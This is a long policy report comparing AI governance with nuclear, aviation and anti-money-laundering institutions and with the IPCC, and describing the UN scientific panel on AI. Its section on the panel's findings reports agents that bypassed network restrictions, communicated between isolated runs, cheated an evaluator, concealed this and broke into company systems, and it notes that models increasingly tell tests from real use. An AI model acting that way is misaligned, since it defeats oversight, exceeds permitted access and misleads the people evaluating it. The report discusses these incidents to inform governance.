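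Model weights are much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues, in a study covered by Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), observe that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. An inspector could account for every chip in a country and still know nothing about a model that someone had downloaded there. Hardware controls would still have some value, because running many copies of a large model takes a lot of chips.

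Chips emit no radiation to detect, but a data centre that trains frontier models needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide. In another work that Hatz reviews, Baker studied nuclear arms control and argued that AI verification might become as manageable as nuclear verification, but that governments would have to focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

Existing models fit the political conditions of AI worst. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the leading powers from compulsory inspection. An AI agency that copied it would have no right to inspect laboratories in the United States or China. Private ownership is another obstacle, because a government that agreed to inspections would also need legal power to open its companies' laboratories to inspectors.

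The bargain of technology in exchange for inspections is also weaker for AI, because a country that wants AI can already buy access from a company or download a published model. An offer of technology would persuade it to admit inspectors only if the agency had something better, such as chips or models the country could not get elsewhere.

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have to track chips and data centres, lower its thresholds as training became cheaper, and oversee models before anyone published their weights. It would also have to inspect the leading powers from the start. These changes would remove much of what made the IAEA acceptable to its founding states. Ian Stewart, a critic cited in Maas and Villalobos, would copy a more modest part of the IAEA's work, its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulation is ready for a nuclear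 programme.

### The dispute over nuclear lessons

In 2023, AI experts and company heads supported the idea of an IAEA for AI, while nuclear specialists objected, according to an essay from CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) also opposed the idea, arguing that AI and nuclear technology are very different.

An AI Frontiers article argues at more length against using nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI. It says non-proliferation works like an export cartel, in which a few suppliers withhold something nobody can get without them, and AI has no such input. AI is also a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Finally, even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so there is no single acquisition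 to prevent. The article recommends working through bodies that set standards for widely available technologies.

This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI in general away from other countries, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to the most capable models, which is what the Finnish call proposes. The article also acknowledges that superintelligence, a concept it describes as ambiguous and unproven, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. In that case, having or lacking the technology could matter as much as it does with nuclear weapons.

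Hatz offers a different reply, that people can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI closely resembles nuclear technology. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, followed up reference lists, and kept 43 works that use the nuclear domain to derive lessons for AI governance. They address four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, including the Baruch Plan;
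- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, including the IAEA;
- domestic safety regulation, including liability and accident reporting at nuclear plants.

Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and several would combine features of different institutions. But Hatz found that researchers use the nuclear comparison for much more than designing institutions. They borrow terms from deterrence theory to describe rivalry between states, even where AI rivalry takes another form. They also draw warnings from past failures. Ord, for instance, documented how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve a long lead. The Baruch Plan makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments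 once seriously considered handing a dangerous technology to an international authority.

Hatz's selection favours this conclusion. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations, so critics who dismiss the comparison briefly would not appear among the 43. Her central point still holds. The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan is a warning against drafting an AI treaty that would lock in one country's lead, even if chips have little in common with uranium. But the physical differences between them matter a great deal in judging whether inspections would work.

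### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), one of the bodies that AI Frontiers prefers, sets safety standards for flying and helps states apply them. It grew out of a conference of 52 nations in Chicago in 1944 and now has 193 members.

In the Microsoft collection, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards. A technical panel researches a problem and drafts a standard, which a 19-member commission reviews. The 36-member Council can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Member states then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect four months after adoption unless a majority objects. A state may notify ICAO that it will deviate from the standard. ICAO audits each state's laws and regulations, but not its airlines, and publishes the findings.

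ICAO cannot punish anyone, so its members enforce its standards. In May 2021, American regulators found that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The restrictions lasted until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating with American technical help.

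The aviation system works because aircraft have to land and governments can refuse to let them. Losing access to the American market is especially expensive because it is so large. Governments also all want to prevent crashes, and investigators can often find the cause of one, partly because ICAO has standardised flight recorders.

AI meets these conditions only in part. Governments have some shared interest in preventing accidents, but researchers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, which makes it harder to write a good standard. A model also reaches its users over a network or as a copied file, without passing through a checkpoint like an airport. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could instead restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body has not certified. Trager and colleagues, whose plan Maas and Villalobos describe, would extend the restriction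 to products whose supply chains include uncertified AI. Customs officers might be able to enforce the restriction on a chatbot, but they would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car.

The larger difficulty is that the United States, which does much of the enforcement in aviation, would be the main country under scrutiny in AI, and it opposes new oversight bodies. Another large market, such as the European Union, would have to enforce the standards instead and accept the consequences of turning away American models. The standards would also have to change faster than they do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) responds slowly to urgent safety problems, and individual states had to decide whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

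### The money-laundering task force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how much governments can coordinate without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to coordinate policy against money laundering, and its standards now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It has about 40 members, whose officials evaluate one another's policies in depth.

Since 2010 the FATF has kept "grey" and "black" lists of countries that fall short of its standards, which it announces three times a year. It does not order anyone to act on the lists, but banks in other countries typically impose higher costs and longer delays on clients from listed countries. Morse considers this pressure extremely effective at improving compliance. The standards have spread to some 200 economies, and Ho and colleagues note that many governments outside the FATF adopt them because they expect to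 benefit.

Several conditions make this possible. Countries need foreign banks, and those banks have their own reasons to avoid risky clients. The founders were few and broadly agreed on the problem. Because their standards are not law, they can revise them without parliaments having to ratify the changes.

The informality would be the easiest feature to copy for AI. A group of governments could agree on standards for frontier developers, evaluate one another's regulators and revise the standards every year. The pressure would be harder to reproduce because it depends on businesses being able and willing to refuse to deal with badly regulated developers. Cloud companies, chip sellers and insurers could refuse, but governments would probably have to give them a reason by making them liable for some of the harm those developers cause.

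The FATF has also succeeded only in a limited sense. Morse's evidence concerns whether countries comply with the standards, and a country can improve its rules while criminals continue to launder money there. Governments can tolerate some laundering, but they could not tolerate the same rate of failure in AI if the worst case is a published model that helps someone start a pandemic.

The United States and China both belong to the FATF and have let foreign officials evaluate how they police their banks, which is more outside scrutiny than either has accepted for its AI laboratories. But the FATF's lists work best against countries that need the large financial centres more than those centres need them. Most of the world depends on American or Chinese AI models, so businesses elsewhere would find it costly to act on a listing of either country.

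## How comparisons influence policymakers and the public

A comparison can affect policy even when the precedent fits AI badly, because people often act on it before anyone checks whether it fits. A minister who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons may consult arms control specialists, while one who hears that it is like electricity may consult economists, who will give different advice. Researchers have described this influence in detail but have measured little of it.

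### Five stages of influence

Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 comparisons and labels for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He sorts them into five categories:

- what AI is, such as a brain or a black box;
- how it works, such as an agent or a pattern-matcher;
- how people relate to it, such as a tool or an animal;
- how people use it, such as a weapon or the new electricity;
- what side effects it has, such as pollution or existential risk.

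The list includes plain terms such as "software" because Maas thinks that neutral-sounding descriptions also direct people's attention. He thinks a comparison can be more or less suitable for a given purpose, but not strictly wrong.

Maas describes five stages at which a comparison can influence the response to a technology, and illustrates them with separate cases. The nuclear comparison shows how the stages could connect:

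1. Developers decide what to build and publish. A laboratory that thinks of its models as weapons will guard the weights, whereas one that thinks of AI as open science will be more inclined to release them.
2. Researchers decide what to study. The nuclear comparison attracts specialists in deterrence and arms control, who know more about rivalry between states than about labour markets.
3. Officials decide which problems deserve attention. If they think of AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they will worry about arms races and proliferation. If they think of it as the new electricity, they will pay more attention to industry and inequality.
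4. Officials then choose a remedy. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that IAEA staff work inside nuclear facilities, and he uses this precedent to argue for a UN technical presence at AI laboratories.
5. Legislators and courts decide which law applies. Export controls seem natural for something like weapons material, but they need a threshold. Maas warns that American export rules for "high-performance computers" in the 1990s treated the technology as far too static.

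At each stage, something other than the nuclear comparison may explain the outcome. The US government applied export controls to an Anthropic model in 2026, but such controls also cover many goods unrelated to nuclear weapons. Accascina could have based much of his case on the model tests that Britain and the United States already run.

Naming an older institution can also imply a comparison. Calling for "a CERN for AI" implies that AI mainly needs shared research, while calling for "an IAEA for AI" implies that it needs policing. Maas argues that such names affect which problems people think require global governance and whether they think a new organisation is feasible.

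One of Maas's historical cases is the term "cyberspace". For over a decade, the US military described the internet as another domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas says this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* makes the more cautious claim that the language helped to justify these changes. That claim is easier to defend, since the military had networks to protect regardless of the term used.

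A vivid comparison does not always win support. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasising the injuries these weapons cause. According to work that Maas cites, the same approach has been less successful against "killer robots".

### What experiments have measured

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of presenting AI on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" (the "social progress" frame). Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both statements, and a control group read neither.

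Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three answers into an index from 0 to 4, where higher scores mean more support for AI. The average was 2.59 in the social progress group, 2.55 in the group that read both statements, 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 in the Pandora's box group.

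Only the difference between the social progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers) of 0.17. A randomly chosen person who had read the hopeful social progress statement would be more favourable than one who had read the Pandora's box statement about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either statement changed opinion on its own.

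Participants also saw one of three sets of pictures or none. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement and saw images of Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the alarming statement and saw menacing machines from films. These are the extremes of 16 combinations, so the gap between them probably overstates the effect of a typical pairing.

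The experiment provides little evidence about comparisons with earlier technologies. Participants read a list of dangers without the words "Pandora's box", and the questions did not mention treaties, inspections or international bodies. Participants read the statements once and answered immediately. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that longer or repeated messages might have stronger effects, and call for research on how long the effects last.

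A 2011 experiment on crime is closer to the subject. According to Maas, participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. But most of the virus group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe this line of research in stronger terms in *From tools to thieves*, saying that the virus framing led people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. A reader who saw only their summary would think that one word had reversed the majority's view.

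Cheng and colleagues found that the metaphors people use for AI are related to their attitudes toward it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" and kept 11,790 answers. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. People who called AI a thief, for example, tended to trust it less. But their distrust may have led them to choose that word, so the study cannot show that metaphors cause attitudes.

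Claims about the phrase "arms race" have even less experimental support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments which see AI as a race say they support responsible AI but delay or weaken concrete rules. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that the race metaphor emphasises speed over safety. Both accounts are plausible, but a government with a real rival might put off regulation whatever words it used. Researchers could test the claims better by describing the same rivalry as a race to some officials, chosen at random, and as a shared danger to the others, then asking both groups about specific rules.

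Findings about the public may not apply to officials, who have advisers, hear many competing comparisons, and must consider budgets and alliances. Officials also use comparisons to persuade others, usually after settling on a policy. Stone warns that researchers can make claims about political language look better founded than they are by citing experiments from other fields.

### "An IAEA for AI", from 2023 to 2026

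In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that an international authority like the IAEA should be able to inspect AI systems and require audits once a project passed a threshold of capability or computing power. Guterres said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

The comparison attracted a great deal of attention, but the UN did not follow it. In September 2024 Guterres's advisory body on AI chose not to recommend an agency for the time being, and in 2025 governments in the General Assembly set up a scientific panel, which is closer to the IPCC.

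The nuclear comparison returned in September 2026. On the 16th, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, showed that a candidate to succeed Guterres was using it. Finland and Norway made their call five days later. According to Anews, Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies. This links the initiative to the industry's warnings, though not to OpenAI's original proposal.

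Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* quotes the call's proposal for an institution, which lists functions and does not mention the IAEA. Guterres repeated the list when he welcomed the initiative. Stubb and Støre made the nuclear comparison in remarks to journalists. Stubb called a body like the IAEA within the UN "our personal preference", according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. He added that the options should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it came under the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up.

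DCNews nevertheless began its article by saying that 22 states were proposing a monitoring agency similar to the one for atomic energy. Someone who read only that would think the signatories had agreed to much more than they had.

The comparison has probably helped to keep the idea of inspections in public debate since 2023, but there is little sign that it has changed a government's decision. The UN created a panel, and the proposal in the 2026 call omits the comparison. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued at the Security Council against new international structures that could constrain innovation (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). In November Guterres asked countries for a "framework" within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), but a framework need not include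 an agency.

A record of negotiators citing IAEA safeguards as their reason for adding a right to enter laboratories to a draft treaty would be better evidence of influence.

### The renaming of AI as "super intelligence"

A new name can work like a comparison, because it puts a technology in a different category. Academics have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it that way in a 1998 paper (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, citing the Associated Press). On 22 September 2026, President Trump announced that his administration would use "super intelligence" for AI in general. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

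The White House has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump said that the technology was "not artificial" and was bigger than the internet or the Industrial Revolution, according to Hindustan Times' *'Far bigger than internet'*. The official reason, given in an executive order a week after the announcement, was that today's frontier systems go well beyond what the old term was meant to cover, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), instead presents the change as part of an effort to improve the technology's poor public image. A survey that randomly assigned the two names could test whether the new one helps. It might not, since many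 people know "superintelligence" from warnings about human extinction.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. It tells federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in their official communications, but it does not change any statute or impose duties on companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). For now, the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reported that the Navy soon ordered its commands to review their public material within 30 days, and that the National Science Foundation and other science agencies began to update theirs.

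China accepted the US use of "super intelligence" for AI but did not adopt the term. After his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry would not confirm this, but said on 26 September that it "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. The ministry's statement used "artificial intelligence". Despite the difference in terms, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

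The scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that changing the terminology would not explain why heavy spending on AI had not raised productivity much outside the information technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The name seems to have followed American policy rather than changed it. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears about AI before the announcement, and Kratsios used the new term in the same speech in which he opposed new international structures. The name did change how agencies write, and it could have larger effects later. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition. Only Congress can enact one, but a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. Trump has also said the Securities and Exchange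 Commission will make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a free speech challenge in court.

The two meanings of "superintelligence" are already a problem for anyone who wants to write limits on AI. On 23 September, the day after Trump's announcement, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover every chatbot under the administration's definition, but only machines that do not yet exist under Bostrom's. Treaty negotiators would face the same ambiguity, and could avoid it by using measured capabilities to define which systems a treaty covers.

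### Checking a comparison in a speech or policy paper

Maas suggests that policymakers ask which features a comparison emphasises, which it hides, and what other comparison someone could have chosen. Readers can turn these questions, and the lessons of the two cases, into a few checks:

- Restate the proposal without the comparison. "We need an IAEA for AI" might become "international inspectors should examine training runs above a certain size". If the text does not contain enough detail for this, the speaker has not yet made a proposal that anyone can assess.
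- Try another comparison that fits the same danger. Pandemics cross borders and kill people, but they suggest early warning and stockpiles of medicine rather than inspectors. If the remedy changes with the comparison, it needs an argument of its own.
- Look for what the comparison leaves out. Officials who think of AI as a consumer product may examine it when it goes on sale and miss dangers that arise during development, such as an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it.
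- Find the verb in the sentence that commits someone to something. A government that agrees to "explore" an institution has not agreed to fund it or admit its staff.
- Look up the definition of the main term. American officials and AI researchers, for example, now use "super intelligence" in different senses.
- Check what the speaker wanted before making the comparison. If the policy is the same, the comparison is probably there to persuade others, and the reader should look elsewhere for the reasons behind it.

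## Agreeing on the scientific evidence

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about what a treaty should forbid. A scientific assessment can narrow their disagreement about the danger. The IPCC has published such assessments of climate change since 1990, and the UK government said it helped inspire the principles behind the first international assessment of AI safety.

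### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists write its reports. Its report on the physical science of climate change, published in August 2021, took a little over four years.

Work began with a scoping meeting in May 2017, where experts drafted an outline that the member governments approved that September. Governments that have chosen the questions find it harder to dismiss the answers as irrelevant. But they can also exclude awkward questions, and a topic that becomes important later may have to wait for the next report.

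Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors. The IPCC's bureau, scientists whom governments elect, chose 234 of them based on expertise and regional balance. A report with authors from dozens of countries is hard to dismiss as the work of one bloc. But such a large group is slow to organise, and some leading specialists will not do years of unpaid work.

The authors sent a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. Reviewers submitted about 78,000 comments in total. The authors had to answer each one in writing, and separate review editors checked the answers. This process catches errors and gives critics a chance to object, but it took about two years, and the authors could not use papers accepted after January 2021.

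IPCC reports give a level of confidence for their main findings, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The level combines a rating of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with a rating of the agreement between studies (low, medium or high). Where scientists can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. Ministers who know these definitions can tell firm claims from tentative ones. However, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in experiments that many readers take "very likely" to mean a good deal less than 90%.

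Finally, government delegates approve each line of the summary for policymakers by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse changes that the full report does not support. This process makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets a determined delegation weaken or delete sentences it dislikes. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed from another summary charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report.

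The review rounds do most to make an IPCC report accurate, and the approval session does most to make governments accept it. The two main assessments of AI have some form of review but no approval session.

### The two AI assessments

After the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. Subject specialists review early drafts. Government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies then review a combined draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which know their own models best but have an interest in how the report describes them.

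The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings and their own approaches to AI. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

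| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Over 30 writers under one chair, with more than 100 experts contributing | 40 members, led by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa |
| Selection | Britain commissioned the chair; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
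| Mandate | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Publications | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first brief in September 2026, full report due in 2027 |
| Control of the text | The writers, under the chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN digital technologies office, with other UN agencies |

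Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel needs governments to approve its text, and neither makes formal policy recommendations, but governments still have some influence. British officials help run the Safety Report's secretariat, and the UK government (2025) agreed to continue this arrangement until the participating countries find the secretariat a permanent home. UN panel members promise to take no instructions from any government, but states have already tried to steer them. At the General Assembly meeting that appointed the panel, China asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the UN. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's close links to state institutions. Britain urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

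Funding is another concern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. Even if true, this would not show that any of the panel's findings are wrong, but it could damage the panel's reputation, on which it depends heavily because it has no legal powers. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 after an outside review recommended one. Steady funding from member states would also help protect a panel's reputation.

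The two assessments are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers also sit on the UN panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

### What they conclude about advanced AI

In February, Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but still failed at some simpler tasks. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress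 up to 2030 would slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 contains similar findings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. It could not say with confidence whether AI's help with individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, or how much AI adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic. Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

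On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It examines an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR. According to the brief, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

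In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel gives two explanations. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem that stricter isolation of the agents could largely fix. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Better isolation would limit the damage from such agents but would not change their goals.

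The evidence for what the agents did is fairly strong, since both the companies and an outside investigator examined it. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because these agents were in cybersecurity exercises, where developers want them to be good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Agents doing office work might break rules less often. The panel concludes only that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability.

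### Testing the IPCC model on AI

The IPCC could draw on decades of published climate research, and its 2021 report cited more than 14,000 works. Research on advanced AI is much younger, and much of it appears as preprints that no journal has reviewed. The panel relied on many of these, along with technical reports by AI companies. On some questions it had only a few studies, and their results conflicted. One found that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect.

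The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement would suit the AI safety literature quite well, because it is useful for a minister to know that a finding has "limited evidence, low agreement". The IPCC's probability terms would be harder to apply. Climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that escape human control.

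An AI panel also needs access to evidence that companies keep private. According to the UN panel, developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The September brief was possible because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed what had happened. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage further with the panel. The panel has no power to demand data, but joint model tests by national institutes could fill some of the gap.

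The pace of change is the hardest problem for the IPCC's procedure. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a report takes T months to write and the doubling time is d months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the report is finished.

| Time from start to publication | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
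|---|---|---|
| 3 months, like the UN panel's preliminary report | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months, like an annual report | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 48 months, slightly less than the IPCC report of 2021 | About 116 times | About 4,100 times |

The trend may not last four years, and it covers only some kinds of software work. Even so, an AI report that followed the full IPCC timetable would describe systems that few people still used. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The OpenAI agents began getting around their restrictions in May, while the panel was still writing its preliminary report. The report, published on 1 July, used laboratory experiments to illustrate how AI systems violate safety instructions.

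To respond faster, the panel adds short briefs between its annual reports. It released the September brief less than three months after the events, as an "advance unedited version" that it can correct later. It could not have done so with two rounds of review and an approval session. Without those steps, however, governments have not committed themselves to the findings, and outside experts have had less opportunity to challenge them.

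The Global Dialogue moves more slowly than the panel. Its first meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the preliminary report came out, which left delegations little time to study it. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. By then the September brief will be about eight months old, and the length of agents' tasks could have doubled once or twice more. A short online session after each brief would let governments respond sooner.

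Governments could also approve reports faster by voting when they cannot reach consensus. Before the UN created its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve each report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The same majority could amend the text. No single government could then block a report. However, an outvoted government could still reject the findings, and a two-thirds majority could rewrite a sentence it found inconvenient. Governments that adopt this method should keep the IPCC's rule that authors may refuse changes the evidence does not support. Approval would suit the summary of an annual report better than a brief on a recent incident.

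### The US objection

The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN. She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quoted her as saying that AI governance is not for the UN "to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

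The usual reply is that the panel cannot dictate anything, which is legally correct. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. No state has to act on a finding, and the Global Dialogue is a place for discussion.

But an assessment can still put pressure on governments, and the panel does not always keep its promise to avoid prescribing policy. In a passage on chatbots, its preliminary report states that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively a policy recommendation. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues from a very different position that the panel's questions are political, because its members must decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He worries that the UN's enthusiasm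 for spreading AI will make poorer countries more dependent on large technology companies.

Governments can reject rules that a scientific assessment supports, as the United States has done in climate policy. The IPCC's first report helped to prepare the UN climate convention of 1992, which the United States ratified. The second informed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States signed but never ratified. American officials have reason to expect that a scientific panel on AI will strengthen calls for rules, but they could still reject those rules.

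US opposition does more harm to the panel's access to evidence. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Two Americans serve on the panel as individuals, but they cannot require American developers to share test results. The 2026 Safety Report also lists China but not the US government among those that nominated its advisers, and gives no reason for the US absence.

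## Testing AI models jointly

Government institutes can produce some of the test results that the UN panel lacks, and several have tested models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its *Mission statement* (2024). Its members are institutes or government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

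Network members can divide the work of a test and contribute languages or skills that a single institute lacks. A government may also be slower to dismiss results that its own staff helped to produce. But two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they test it differently, so the Network has concentrated on testing methods.

### How a joint test works

1. The institutes agree on the risk and on exactly what to measure. "Cyber risk" might mean a model's skill at breaking into computers or its willingness to help a criminal do so. If the institutes leave this open, they may produce a precise score that settles neither question.
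2. They choose the tasks. If the tasks are too easy, every model does well and the scores do not separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. If the tasks are public, a developer may have trained its model on them, which inflates the score. Scale AI, an American company, therefore kept private the 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The drawback is that other countries cannot easily check such a test.
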